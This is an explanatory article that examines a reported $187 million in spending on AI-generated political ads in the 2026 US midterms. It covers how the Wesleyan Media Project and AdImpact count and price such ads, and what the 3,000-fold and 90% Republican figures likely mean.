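# The $187 million spent on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms

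## What was reported, and by whom

An AI-generated political ad is one made or altered at least partly with generative AI, software that produces images, video, speech or text on request. Some of these ads are deepfakes, which are realistic footage or audio of a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. The term also covers ads that use AI only for a backdrop or a cartoon and deceive nobody. AI-generated ads were rare in the 2024 American elections but far more common before the midterms of 3 November 2026, which filled every seat in the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most governorships.

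Nine days after the vote, Nieman Lab, a Harvard-based site that covers the news business, published Andrew Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Deck reported that promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms cost $187 million, more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle (the two years of campaigning that end in a federal election), and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

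The headline, the number and those two sentences make up nearly the whole item. Deck was writing for What We're Reading, a column in which Nieman Lab staff link to other outlets' stories, and he credited this one to Loreben Tuquero at Poynter, a nonprofit journalism institute in Florida. He did not count the ads himself, and he did not mention who had or what qualified as one. The $187 million is a hyperlink, but the link is broken because it has unrelated text where the web address should be. Read literally, his 90% is a share of the ads, not of the money.

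Tuquero writes for PolitiFact, a fact-checking newsroom that the Poynter Institute operates, as Sanders notes in *PolitiFact announces national partner network to cover critical midterm races*. She had already covered AI in elections in December 2024, when she looked back at the presidential race in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Some of that year's misleading images and videos involved AI, but many were what experts call "cheap fakes", genuine material edited deceptively without AI. Politicians also blamed AI. Donald Trump falsely claimed that both a montage of his own gaffes and a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters were AI-generated.

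By the summer of 2026, Tuquero had described an online ad about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas (*AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, 2026). In the ad, he appears to be wearing a dress and singing about transgender children in a loose parody of "My Favorite Things" from *The Sound of Music*. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, published the ad, which drew millions of views.

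### Whose count it probably is

The most likely source of the $187 million figure is the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut that tracks US political advertising. Its comparisons between elections go back to 2012. During 2026 it kept a running list of political ads "generated or enhanced" with AI tools, compiled from news reports, on-screen notices that an ad used AI, and its own monitoring.

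The Wesleyan Media Project names AdImpact, a commercial firm that tracks political ads, as the source of its 2026 spending data. Each total therefore depends on both the project's academics, who decide which ads to count, and AdImpact's estimates of what those ads cost to run.

Deck's item mentions neither. The connection is an inference, based mainly on how well the new number continues an older series. The project published its first count, 33 ads and $19.7 million, on 28 May in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. By 4 September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed at least 164 ads and about $80 million in spending. A month later, two of the project's researchers, Ridout and Franz (2026), were still using roughly those numbers in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political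 ads*, an article for a general audience.

The total then jumped to $137 million on 220 ads in the next update, which covered spending through 11 October. This was the total that circulated in the last weeks of the campaign. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported it in the campaign industry's trade magazine and attributed it to the project. The news site Axios did the same, in a passage that Political Wire reproduced in *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026).

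From $137 million to $187 million is another $50 million, with 23 days left between 11 October and the election. The previous update had added about $57 million in a little over five weeks. A somewhat faster pace at the end is what one would expect, since political advertising bunches up before polling day. (The total can also rise without any new spending, whenever the researchers spot an ad that they had missed.)

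The other two claims are also consistent with other reports. Republican-affiliated sponsors accounted for 88% of the estimated spending in the Wesleyan count in October, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). The New York Times put the Republican share of the ads themselves at more than 80 percent, as quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). A 3,000-fold increase to $187 million implies that 2024 spending was no more than about $62,000. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, described that cycle's spending as "virtually nothing".

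The $187 million figure probably comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, but this is not certain. In late November, the newest release on the project's *2026 Elections* page (2026) was dated 30 October, and none of the releases there gave that total. If the figure is the project's, Tuquero presumably got it from the researchers directly or from data they updated without a press release. She may instead have used someone else's count, though its total would have had to be very close to the one Wesleyan's count was approaching.

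### Who buys political ads, and what the money buys

Deck's headline uses "political campaigns" loosely to mean the ads' buyers. An ad's sponsor, meaning whoever pays for it, may be a candidate, a party committee or an outside group. Outside groups include super PACs and political nonprofits. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their ads with a candidate. Political nonprofits, such as Citizens for Sanity, generally do not have to name their donors.

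The Wesleyan Media Project estimates that the Senate race in Texas drew over $112 million of advertising between 8 and 27 September. Outside groups supplied 82.5 percent of that, or more than $90 million. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, spent almost nothing on ads apart from about $800,000 that he coordinated with his party. Most of the ads attacking his opponent, Talarico, in those weeks therefore probably came from outside groups.

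These sponsors buy ads on broadcast television, cable, connected TV (CTV) and digital media. Broadcast television, the traditional medium, consists of local stations that anyone can receive over the air. CTV is video that reaches a television set over the internet, including streaming services. Digital advertising covers social media, search engines and websites.

Ad prices vary a good deal from buyer to buyer. In the weeks before an election, federal law entitles candidates to a broadcast station's lowest rate for a given kind of slot. Outside groups have no such right and usually pay more, so spending is a poor guide to how often an ad ran. In mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project found that pro-Republican advertisers had outspent pro-Democratic ones in Senate races by about $70 million over two weeks ($267 million to $196 million), while Democrats were catching up in the number of times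 their ads aired on broadcast television. The Nieman Lab figure is also a measure of spending.

The $187 million is money spent to promote the ads, which means buying placement such as thirty seconds during the local news, a break in a streamed show, or a position in somebody's feed. Making the ads is a separate expense. A video generated for a few hundred dollars would add millions to the total if its sponsor bought millions of dollars of airtime for it. If a campaign posted a video online without paying to promote it, the total would not change, however many people watched. The millions of views of the Talarico video therefore don't show its share of any spending total.

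The $187 million went to television stations, streaming services and online platforms, as political advertising money usually does, not to AI companies. It was less than 2% of the $10.8 billion that AdImpact had projected for political advertising in the 2025–2026 cycle.

### Ads made with AI, and ads that the AI industry paid for

AI companies were also a source of money in the midterms, a separate story that is easy to confuse with the first. News Times' *I got crushed* (2026) described two networks of super PACs, one with ties to Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the other with ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The groups' names, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and American Mission, are bland, and so are their messages. One ad supported Val Hoyle, a Democratic member of Congress from Oregon, before her May primary. It praised her for standing up to drug companies and fighting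 for local jobs, and a viewer would see no connection to artificial intelligence in those lines.

By June the two networks had spent more than $37 million on races across the country. That is a minimum for the cycle, since the general election was still months away, but it was already well above the $19.7 million in spending on AI-generated ads that the Wesleyan researchers had found in late May.

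The $187 million covers ads made with AI, regardless of who paid for them. The super PAC total covers those groups' spending whether or not they used AI, so it includes conventional spots with a film crew and real constituents. If one of these super PACs used AI to produce an ad and the Wesleyan researchers noticed, the cost of running it would appear in both sums.

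## How AI-generated ads are found and their cost estimated

The Wesleyan researchers can list an ad only after someone notices that its makers used AI. A finished video usually carries no visible record of the tools used to make it, and there are many ads to check. AdImpact's *Cycle in Review 2023-2024* (2024) counts more than 158,000 different political ads on broadcast television alone in the 2024 cycle.

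### How an ad gets onto the list

In September, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) described how it identifies ads that use AI. The easiest to find are those with an AI disclaimer, a notice in the ad that its makers used AI. The researchers also include ads that news media or AdImpact have reported to contain AI-generated or AI-enhanced material. The rest come from the project's coders, many of them students, who watch political ads and record what is in them. When a coder flags an ad as likely to involve AI, the team must confirm that it does before counting the ad.

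The project mentions confirmation only for ads its coders flag, so a disclaimer or a news report is apparently enough by itself. That seems reasonable for disclaimers, since few sponsors would say they used AI if they hadn't. News reports are weaker evidence, though a reporter may have asked the campaign. The project does not explain what its team looks for when it confirms a flag. People can mistake ordinary visual effects for AI or miss a good synthetic shot.

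Once an ad is on the list, the researchers add AdImpact's estimate of the spending on it and classify its sponsor by party. The Republican category includes Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups, and the Democratic category includes their counterparts. Independent candidates and groups with no clear partisan leaning form a third category. Because an outside group's name often reveals little about its politics, the project gets extra information about such groups from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in American politics. The target of an ad doesn't affect its classification, so an ad in which one Republican attacks another before a primary counts as Republican.

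### How AdImpact estimates the cost

AdImpact's estimates for broadcast television and CTV matter most because most political ad money is spent there. The firm's revised projection for the whole 2026 cycle, reported in TV Technology's *Study*, puts broadcast at 48% of political ad spending and CTV at 23%. Spending on AI-generated ads may be split differently.

Broadcast is the easiest of these media to observe. AdImpact monitors television in all 210 US markets and logs each showing of an ad, called an airing. It recorded 8.3 million political airings on broadcast stations in the 2024 cycle. Federal rules require stations to publish records of the political advertising time they sell, including prices. But a sponsor usually buys a package of slots and may rotate several ads through them. To estimate one ad's cost, a tracking firm has to work out which slots it ran in and what those slots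 were worth.

AdImpact's review of the 2024 cycle gives totals for every medium but doesn't explain how it prices a single spot. An older tracker, the Campaign Media Analysis Group, priced each airing at the expected cost of an ad at that hour. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, used the group's data to study political ads and warned that the figures for the 2000 races "unquestionably underestimate" the real spending.

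The candidates' discount further complicates the estimates. Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan Media Project, said in its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) that Republicans were paying more per ad because they relied more on outside groups. A firm that priced super PAC airings at the candidate rate would therefore underestimate spending, mostly on Republican ads. Nothing suggests that AdImpact makes this mistake, but its estimates depend on a method that outsiders can't inspect.

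CTV ads are harder to track because two households watching the same program at the same moment may see different ones, so nobody can record them all by tuning in. In 2022, AdImpact worked with outside vendors, whose software recognizes videos by their content, to find CTV showings of ads it already knew from broadcast television. That approach could easily miss an ad that ran only on streaming services, although AdImpact may have improved it since. The 2024 cycle was the first in which the firm tracked CTV from beginning to end.

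A tracker that knows a streamed ad appeared still has to estimate its price. MediaRadar, another company that tracks advertising, has published its method for live sports on streaming services. It takes rates for comparable sports on conventional television, along with public data and figures from other firms, and adjusts them for the event, time of day, ad length and position in the broadcast. AdImpact's method may be quite different, but any firm without access to the invoices has to use some kind of model.

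Much of the information about digital ads comes from the companies that sold them. Meta and Google publish databases of the political ads on their platforms with spending figures, which Meta gives as a range for each ad. AdImpact's digital figures for 2024 covered Facebook and Google, and the 2026 figures that the Wesleyan researchers use also include Snapchat and X. According to the Brennan Center, the quality of such data varies greatly, and journalists have found political ads that platforms had left out. After one report in 2023, X released data showing political ad revenue 50 times higher than it had disclosed. X sells few political ads, so an error there would barely change a national total, but a proportionally much smaller error at Meta, which reported more than $1 billion in political ad sales, could matter more.

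### One ad, followed through

Michael Franz, another director of the project, has described an ad from the race for governor of Maine in which a Republican candidate holds a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back. The project has not published the ad's cost, so the amounts below are invented, except for the price of an airing. That price, about $640, is AdImpact's 2024 broadcast total of $5.35 billion divided by its 8.3 million airings.

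Suppose a station in Portland shows the ad. AdImpact detects it, stores it as a new unique ad and adds every later airing to the same record. Over three weeks, the ad runs 300 times on broadcast stations at an estimated cost of $192,000. AdImpact also attributes $60,000 of CTV spending and $8,000 of Facebook spending to it, for a total of $260,000.

Researchers at Wesleyan can identify an AI-generated ad by recognizing a deepfake, reading a disclaimer, or finding a newspaper story about it. They add the ad to a list, look up its sponsor, and count the ad and its spending under the sponsor's party. For example, if a Republican paid for an ad with a deepfake of Obama congratulating a rival Republican over a heap of money, the Republican totals would rise by one ad and $260,000. If the sponsor then bought another 100 airings, the spending total would rise by $64,000, but the number of ads would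 stay the same.

The whole $260,000 would count no matter how long Obama is on screen, even if he appeared for three seconds in a thirty-second ad of otherwise ordinary footage.

### What the researchers miss

Franz gave the Maine ad as an example of AI use that is easy to catch. "We miss less obvious uses of AI," he said when the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) published its first count in May. A synthetic crowd behind a candidate can pass for stock footage, and an AI voice for a hired narrator. Editors can also use AI to replace a gray sky or remove a passer-by without viewers noticing.

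Scripts are a harder case because it is unclear whether AI help with them should count. The project includes ads "generated or enhanced" with AI tools, which could cover an ad whose wording a consultant improved with a chatbot, but nobody could tell that by watching. Greenwood cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which 83 percent of political professionals used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59 percent a year earlier, for tasks such as drafting scripts and cutting voiceovers. If every ad made with some AI help counted, the 220 that the project had found by mid-October would be a small fraction of the true number.

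Sponsors often aren't required to disclose AI use, and some don't disclose it even when they are. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes a 43-second video for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York. In it, AI versions of New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and the governor, Kathy Hochul, stroll through a park and have a conversation that makes them both look bad. The video names Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor but never mentions AI, although state law requires it to. A search for disclaimers would miss this ad, but a coder watching it would probably catch it, as would anyone who followed the news, since the state Democratic Party filed a complaint.

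The project therefore has good reason to call its totals an undercount, but the size of the undercount in dollars is unclear. Expensive ads run more often, so more coders and reporters see them, and the ads they miss may be cheaper on average. But the sponsors with the most money can also afford the most polished ads, in which AI is hardest to spot.

### Whether the total could also be too high

The list leaves out some AI-generated ads, but the dollar total can still overstate how much AI there was in political advertising, because it includes each ad's full placement cost even if only part of the ad was AI-generated.

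According to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026), Citizens for Sanity paid six figures for the campaign with a deepfake of James Talarico singing in a dress. A conventional ad with one AI-generated picture of an empty factory would add as much to the total if it had the same budget. Other ads fall between these two. PolitiFact reported that in March the National Republican Senatorial Committee published one in which a synthetic Talarico reads aloud posts that the real Talarico had written on X.

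Counting an ad's full cost is better than splitting it between the synthetic and ordinary parts, because screen time is a poor guide to how much the synthetic part matters. A two-second fake quotation may be the whole point of an ad, while a synthetic backdrop can be unimportant even if it fills the screen for thirty seconds. The full cost at least shows clearly how much sponsors spent on showing ads that contained some AI. As a measure of spending on deepfakes, or of deception, the total is too high by an unknown amount.

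Errors could also make the total too high. Coders may occasionally flag an ad that contains no AI, and the team may agree. AdImpact's estimates can be too high or too low, so the "at least $19.7 million" that the project reported in May was a less reliable minimum than its count of 33 ads. Still, the cost estimates would have to be far too high to offset the spending on AI-generated ads that nobody noticed.

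### How the search changed during 2026

For its first count, the Wesleyan Media Project relied on disclaimers, news stories and monitoring for deepfakes. Its coders had just started and had not yet coded all the ads that had aired by 24 May. By September they were flagging ads in earnest, and the project was looking for "AI visuals" in general, whether or not an ad faked a real person.

Some of the growth between May and September must therefore come from more thorough searching, and the list changed as one would expect if so. Disclaimers, which make an ad easy to find, appeared on 48 percent of the ads in May and 31 percent in September. The average cost per ad fell from about $600,000 to under $490,000, perhaps because coders were finding smaller ads that no reporter had written about. Neither change proves that the search became more thorough. For instance, sponsors may have become less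 willing to label their ads.

Some of the growth was real. Ridout said in May that 20 of the first 33 ads had premiered since the beginning of April, though reporters are most likely to write about recent ads. Spending would have risen in the autumn even if neither AI use nor the search had changed, since 51 percent of all political ad spending in the 2024 cycle came in the last eight weeks. Premiere dates would help separate these causes, but the September release doesn't include them. If many of the ads that the researchers added over the summer had first run in the winter, more thorough searching would explain more of the increase.

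### Which ads are likeliest to be noticed

Relying on news coverage makes the list more likely to include ads that make good stories. Fact-checkers are probably more likely to examine an ad in which a senator appears to say something outrageous than one that uses AI to brighten the town behind a candidate. In June, the Washington Examiner reported that campaigns used AI almost exclusively in attack ads. Three months later, *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026) described candidates also using it to improve their own image. Campaigns may have changed how they used AI over the summer, or the flattering uses may have taken longer to notice. The project's broader search for AI visuals should have reduced this bias, but it still depends on a coder noticing something odd.

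The chance of finding an AI-generated ad depends partly on where it runs. About 30 states require some kind of AI disclaimer in political ads, and where sponsors comply, the ads are easy to find. Elsewhere, the researchers rely on news reports and on spotting the ads themselves. A state with a disclaimer law could therefore have more ads on the list than a state without one, even if campaigns in both used AI equally. National reporters also pay more attention to a Senate race in Texas than to a state legislative race. The 220 ads in the October count ran in 34 states, but these differences make it risky to rank the states by how much AI their campaigns used.

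### Other counts

Two months before the project published its count, NBC News reported that at least 15 campaign ads with AI-generated content had run since November. A 22 March post on the forum Democratic Underground reproduces the start of the story (highplainsdem, 2026, *AI-generated ads are trickling into political campaigns, sparking big worries*).

NBC's 15 ads are best compared with the ads the Wesleyan project knew of from the same months, rather than with its much larger later totals. Of the project's first 33 ads, 13 had premiered before April. NBC's journalists had therefore found slightly more ads in less than five months than the project's first list contained for the whole cycle up to that point.

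Differences in scope may explain part of this. NBC included school board campaigns and also counted radio, citing an ad in which Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, used an AI imitation of Governor Maura Healey's voice. The Wesleyan project said its 33 ads ran on broadcast television, connected TV and digital venues, and did not mention radio. NBC also did not need a cost estimate for each ad. Even so, the comparison suggests that the May list was missing ads from early in the cycle, as the project said.

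Definitions affected counts of AI use in the 2024 election even more. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) described how their team at New York University tried to build an archive of AI in political communication. They asked consultants for examples and received very few, possibly because voters dislike the technology. Research assistants then checked the political ads on Meta and Google by hand for a small gray label reading "digitally created", because the platforms left the label out of the data that researchers can download.

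The team found 71 cases. Three similar projects had fewer than 100 each, while researchers at Purdue University had just under 500, but they included posts by ordinary users and went back to 2017. Many of these cases would not have qualified for the Wesleyan list. The New York archive contains Donald Trump's satirical AI images, a robocall with a fake Joe Biden and a voter pamphlet that a language model reportedly drafted. For the same election, the Wesleyan researchers identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads.

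Ridout, Fowler and Franz have also changed data suppliers. Their study of television advertising in 2024, *Understanding the Message(s)* (2025), used data from Vivvix/CMAG, while the 2026 figures come from AdImpact. The two suppliers may record different ads and price them differently, but that could explain only a small part of the gap between $50,000 and the 2026 sums.

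## What the $187 million, 3,000-fold and 90% figures mean

Deck's three figures are easiest to judge against the totals the Wesleyan researchers published during the campaign. The averages here are spending divided by the number of ads.

| Published | Spending to date | Ads | Average per ad | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | $19.7 million | 33 | $597,000 | 70% | not given |
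| 4 September | just under $80 million | 164 | $488,000 | 80% | 83% |
| 15 October | over $137 million | 220 | $623,000 | 81% | 88% |
| 12 November | $187 million | not given | unknown | 90%, as Deck worded it | not given |

The first three rows are the project's own counts, and the October count ends on 11 October. The last row is Deck's figure, which probably also came from Wesleyan. If it didn't, it doesn't belong in the series.

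### How fast the total grew

Between the May and September releases, the total rose by about $60 million in 14 weeks, or a little over $4 million a week. From the September release until 11 October, it rose by about $11 million a week. If the last $50 million covers the 23 days before the election, the pace was then about $15 million a week. All these rates are rough because some older ads were discovered late.

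Sponsors were also buying more advertising of every kind in the last weeks. According to the Wesleyan Media Project, spending on Senate races approached $500 million in the 20 days from 8 to 27 September and was $463 million in the next 14 days, an increase of about a third in the weekly rate. The rate rose again in the second half of October in most of the states with big Senate races. Weekly spending on AI-generated ads was about 40% higher in the final stretch than in September and early October, which is close to what the overall increase in ad spending would produce by itself.

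The average cost per ad fell over the summer and then rose. Between September and mid-October, the project added 56 ads and $57 million, or just over $1 million per new ad. The new ads may have cost less than that, since some of the money paid for showing the 164 ads already on the list again. Deck doesn't mention how many ads the final total covers. At October's average cost, $187 million would pay for about 300.

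Spending on individual ads can be far from the average. Wilkins (2026), in *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop*, cites a New York Times report about an ad against Mike Mazzei, a Republican candidate for governor of Oklahoma. The group behind the ad had spent over $200,000 on television time, about a third of the October average. The project's releases give only totals, so a few heavily promoted ads could account for much of the money.

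### The 3,000-fold increase

Greenwood and Rogelberg both report that the Wesleyan researchers' total for 2024 was less than $50,000. $187 million is more than 3,740 times that total, so "more than 3,000 times" is correct on the project's numbers and slightly understates the increase.

If Deck or his source got 3,000 by rounding down to the nearest thousand, the 2024 sum was between about $46,750 and $62,000, which includes sums slightly under $50,000. This is weak further evidence that the $187 million came from the project.

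The multiple is nearly useless as a measure of how common AI-generated ads became, because the 2024 total was so close to zero. If the researchers had found one more AI-generated ad from 2024 that cost $600,000, roughly the 2026 average, the 2024 total would be about $650,000. The increase would then be 288-fold instead of 3,740-fold, with no change in the 2026 figures. If they had found only $5,000 in 2024, the increase would be 37,400-fold.

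At AdImpact's average price for the 2024 cycle, about $640 per airing, $50,000 would buy 78 showings of an ad on broadcast television. Political advertisers spent $5.35 billion on broadcast in that cycle, more than $100,000 for every dollar spent on the AI-generated ads that the project found. Ridout described the 2024 spending on AI-generated ads to Rogelberg as "about zero", which is a better summary than any ratio. The increase in dollars also depends much less on the exact 2024 sum than the multiple does. It is about $187 million whether that sum was $50,000 or nothing.

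The researchers probably searched the 2024 ads less closely. In May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) called its AI tracking "a new line of analysis", so the 2024 figure can't have come from the same routine already running that year. Fewer states required AI disclaimers in 2024, and reporters may have been less practiced at recognizing AI-generated ads.

Spending would have grown greatly even if the project had missed most of the 2024 total. If sponsors had spent $5 million on AI-generated ads in that cycle, a hundred times what the project found, spending would still have risen 37-fold. The 71 cases in the New York University archive also suggest that AI was rare in that campaign.

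### AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle

The best-known AI-generated ads of the 2024 cycle came out in 2023. That April, hours after Joe Biden announced he would run again, the Republican National Committee released a video imagining his second term. Its images included a Chinese attack on Taiwan and a San Francisco closed off because of crime. A small caption disclosed that AI had produced all the imagery.

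Two months later, the presidential campaign of Florida governor Ron DeSantis posted a video attacking Donald Trump, his rival for the Republican nomination. The video included real photographs of Trump with Anthony Fauci, a leading government adviser during the Covid-19 pandemic, and AI-generated pictures of Trump hugging him. In July, Never Back Down, a super PAC supporting DeSantis, made an ad in which an AI imitation of Trump's voice criticized Iowa's governor, Kim Reynolds. Trump had written the words in a social media post but had never spoken them aloud.

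The first two videos circulated online and drew a lot of free news coverage, so they would add little or nothing to a count of money spent on placement. The ad with Trump's voice is harder to reconcile with a 2024 total below $50,000. Never Back Down planned to show it on television across Iowa, and a statewide campaign would normally need far more than 78 airings. The ad may have run very little, the project may have missed it, or the project's 2024 figure may cover only ads that ran that year. If the ad ran widely and the figure should have included it, the 3,000-fold multiple would be much smaller, as in the example of the single $600,000 ad.

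The fake Biden robocall, the most notorious use of AI in that cycle, would not count because it reached New Hampshire voters by telephone in January 2024.

Ridout told Rogelberg that campaigns are slow to adopt new technology because they worry about the ethics and about how their own party's voters will react. Tuquero cites a November 2025 study that similarly concluded that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared how the media and the public would respond. They had some reason to worry, since much of the coverage of the 2023 examples was about the use of AI rather than the ads' messages.

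The tools were also worse. All three 2023 ads relied on still pictures or an imitated voice, and none showed a synthetic politician talking convincingly on camera. Software that could turn a written request into realistic video with matching speech became widely available only in 2025. Greenwood attributes some of the change since 2024 to tools that are easier to use, more precise and more abundant.

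It is hard to say whether caution or poor tools mattered more. Ridout points out that AI video had existed for a couple of years before campaigns took it up, which suggests that they remained cautious after the technical obstacles had gone. But early AI video was often visibly wrong, and campaigns had little reason to pay for airtime to show it. The timing of the increase doesn't settle the question either. Most of the AI-generated ads the project had found by late May 2026 had premiered since the start of April, about a year after the better video tools arrived. Caution would explain that delay, but so would campaigns adopting the tools at once and having few ads to make before an election year.

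### Ninety percent of the ads, or of the money?

In mid-October, the Republican share was 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending, so Deck's 90% figure would be a large increase if it measures ads and a small one if it measures spending.

About 178 of the 220 ads on the October list, or 81%, were Republican. To raise that share to 90%, the researchers would have had to add about 200 more ads, all Republican, for a total of 378 out of 420. They had added only 56 in the previous five weeks, about 84% of them Republican, and if that mix had continued, the overall share would have stayed near 81% or 82%. The spending figures also fit poorly with 200 new ads. Even if the older ads had stopped running, $50 million spread over 200 new ones would be $250,000 each, far below the average at any earlier point in the series.

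The 90% figure is plausible as a share of spending. Republican sponsors had spent about $120.6 million of the $137 million total by October, and 90% of $187 million is $168.3 million. To reach that, they would need to have spent $47.7 million of the last $50 million, or about 95%. Their share of the previous increase was also about 95%, as their spending rose from about $66.4 million in September to $120.6 million in October, which is $54.2 million of the $57 million increase. They would have reached 90% of the final total if this pattern continued for another three weeks.

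All these shares are rounded, but that makes little difference. If the September and October percentages are each off by as much as half a point, the Republican share of the September–October increase could be anywhere from 93% to 97%. The required share for the last $50 million could be a few points above or below 95%, so the two ranges overlap substantially.

The 90% figure may instead leave out sponsors with no clear party. Greenwood reports that in October, Democrats paid for 12% of the ads, and the remaining 7% came from independent candidates and groups advertising on ostensibly nonpartisan issues. Among ads from the two parties alone, the Republican share was about 87%. Reaching 90% would take around 60 more Republican ads and no new Democratic ones. This is less far-fetched than 200 more ads, but it still requires Democrats to have stopped making new AI-generated ads just before the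 election.

The 90% is therefore almost certainly a share of the spending, and "of the ads" is probably a slip in a two-sentence summary. In ordinary speech, "90% of AI ads" can mean a share of the money or of the number of ads. If it is a share of the money, Republican sponsors spent about $168 million on AI-generated ads and everyone else spent about $19 million. Republican sponsors probably ran a little over 80% of the ads, which would mean that nearly one in five came from Democrats, independents or issue groups.

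Other reports also got the party shares wrong. Wilkins attributes 80% of the ads to Republicans and 20% to Democrats, but the project's figure for Democrats was 12%. Wilkins apparently counted every ad that was not Republican as Democratic.

### The share of all political advertising

The $187 million was a small part of what American campaigns spent on advertising, although Rogelberg called AI in political ads "a nine-figure budget line". The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put ad spending on the Ohio Senate race at about $100 million in the two weeks to 11 October and $111 million in the next two weeks. That is about $211 million on one race in four weeks, more than was spent on all the AI-generated ads on the list in the entire cycle.

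By 25 October, the project had counted more than $7 billion in ad spending for the cycle. The $187 million spent on AI-generated ads is about 2.7% of that total. This slightly overstates the share, since the $187 million probably includes the last nine days of the campaign and the $7 billion does not. Spending on AI-generated ads by 25 October must have been between the $137 million of two weeks earlier and the final $187 million, which is between 2% and 2.7% of the total by then.

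The share had grown since the spring. In late May, the $19.7 million spent on AI-generated ads was about 1% of the almost $2 billion the project had counted for congressional and governors' races. By late October, total ad spending had grown about three and a half times, while spending on AI-generated ads had grown at least seven times. Better searching accounts for some of that difference, but the rise in the share is a more useful sign of growth than the 3,000-fold multiple, which is measured from a starting amount close to zero.

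The $187 million and the overall spending total don't cover quite the same ads. The project's overall totals include cable, radio and satellite, while it describes the AI-generated ads on its list as running on broadcast television, CTV and digital media. In a June report, the Wesleyan Media Project found that local cable accounted for just over 12% of all spending, and radio, satellite and national network television for another 2.6%. If the $187 million leaves those media out, the comparable total is closer to $6 billion and the share is about 3.1%. On the other hand, the AI list includes some issue ads that aren't about a candidate, and it may include races for lesser state offices, which would make the share look too large. Counting the AI-generated ads that the researchers missed would raise the share by an unknown amount.

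AdImpact eventually projected $11.6 billion of political advertising for the whole cycle, and $187 million is about 1.6% of that. The percentage is lower partly because the projection runs through election day and covers more contests. AdImpact expected spending on races below the level of governor and Congress to exceed its 2022 record of $3.2 billion, and advertisers in those races may use AI more or less often than those in Senate races.

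Both denominators cover only advertising, not polling, travel, rallies, fundraising or getting people to vote, so the share of all campaign spending must be even smaller.

Wilkins overstated the share of midterm ad spending that went to AI-generated ads when he wrote in October that it was "nearly a quarter". He had divided the $137 million by $565 million, a total for House and Senate campaigns that the Wesleyan Media Project had published in early March. The $137 million runs to 11 October and includes races for governor, while the $565 million stops more than seven months earlier and excludes them. The project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* put total ad spending at almost $3 billion by August. Dividing the $137 million by the $7 billion that the project announced ten days after Wilkins's article gives about 2%.

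## Who paid for the ads, and why most were Republican

If Deck's 90% figure is a share of the money, Republican sponsors spent about $168 million on AI-generated ads. The Wesleyan researchers have the data to rank the sponsors but have released only party totals, without breaking them down by candidates, party committees and outside groups.

Journalists have named some of the sponsors. The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, has made more than half a dozen AI-generated ads against Democrats, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*. Ken Paxton's campaign distributed an AI-generated video of Talarico rewriting Genesis, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026). Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted a series of AI-generated ads against his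 Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke. She sent him a cease-and-desist order, according to Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026). It is unclear how much these three sponsors spent promoting the ads.

The sums that reporters do give are small. Citizens for Sanity paid six figures for its Talarico campaign, and the group opposing Mike Mazzei in Oklahoma spent over $200,000 on television time. The Front Line Action, an outside group, made an ad against Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan. EconoTimes mentions the ad alongside a federal filing for $92,187.50 of spending against him. Even if Citizens for Sanity spent just under $1 million, the three sums would total about $1.3 million, less than 1% of the $187 million. Most of the money must have gone into bigger purchases or many other small ones.

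Spending on all ads, with or without AI, suggests that outside groups were bigger buyers than the candidates. In the two weeks to 11 October, the most expensive Senate races were in Ohio, Texas, Michigan and Iowa. The Wesleyan Media Project found that the four Republican candidates spent $3.9 million between them, apparently not counting ads they bought jointly with their party. The four Democrats spent $33.7 million, and outside groups on both sides spent $223 million. Paxton's campaign spent $670,000 of the Republican total. If all of that had gone to AI-generated ads, it would have been half a percent of the $137 million in AI-ad spending that the researchers had counted by then.

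In April, the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Republican national committees and super PACs had saved hundreds of millions of dollars, while Democratic Senate candidates led in fundraising. Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., alone had nearly $350 million. Party committees and super PACs therefore probably paid for most of the Republican AI-generated ads on television, though nothing published shows which ones.

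### What AI changes for a sponsor

The filing on spending against El-Sayed has one of the few public figures for what such an ad costs to make. It lists $12,187.50 for production and $80,000 for media placement. It doesn't identify the ad, so the money may have paid for a different one, and it doesn't show how much of the production involved AI.

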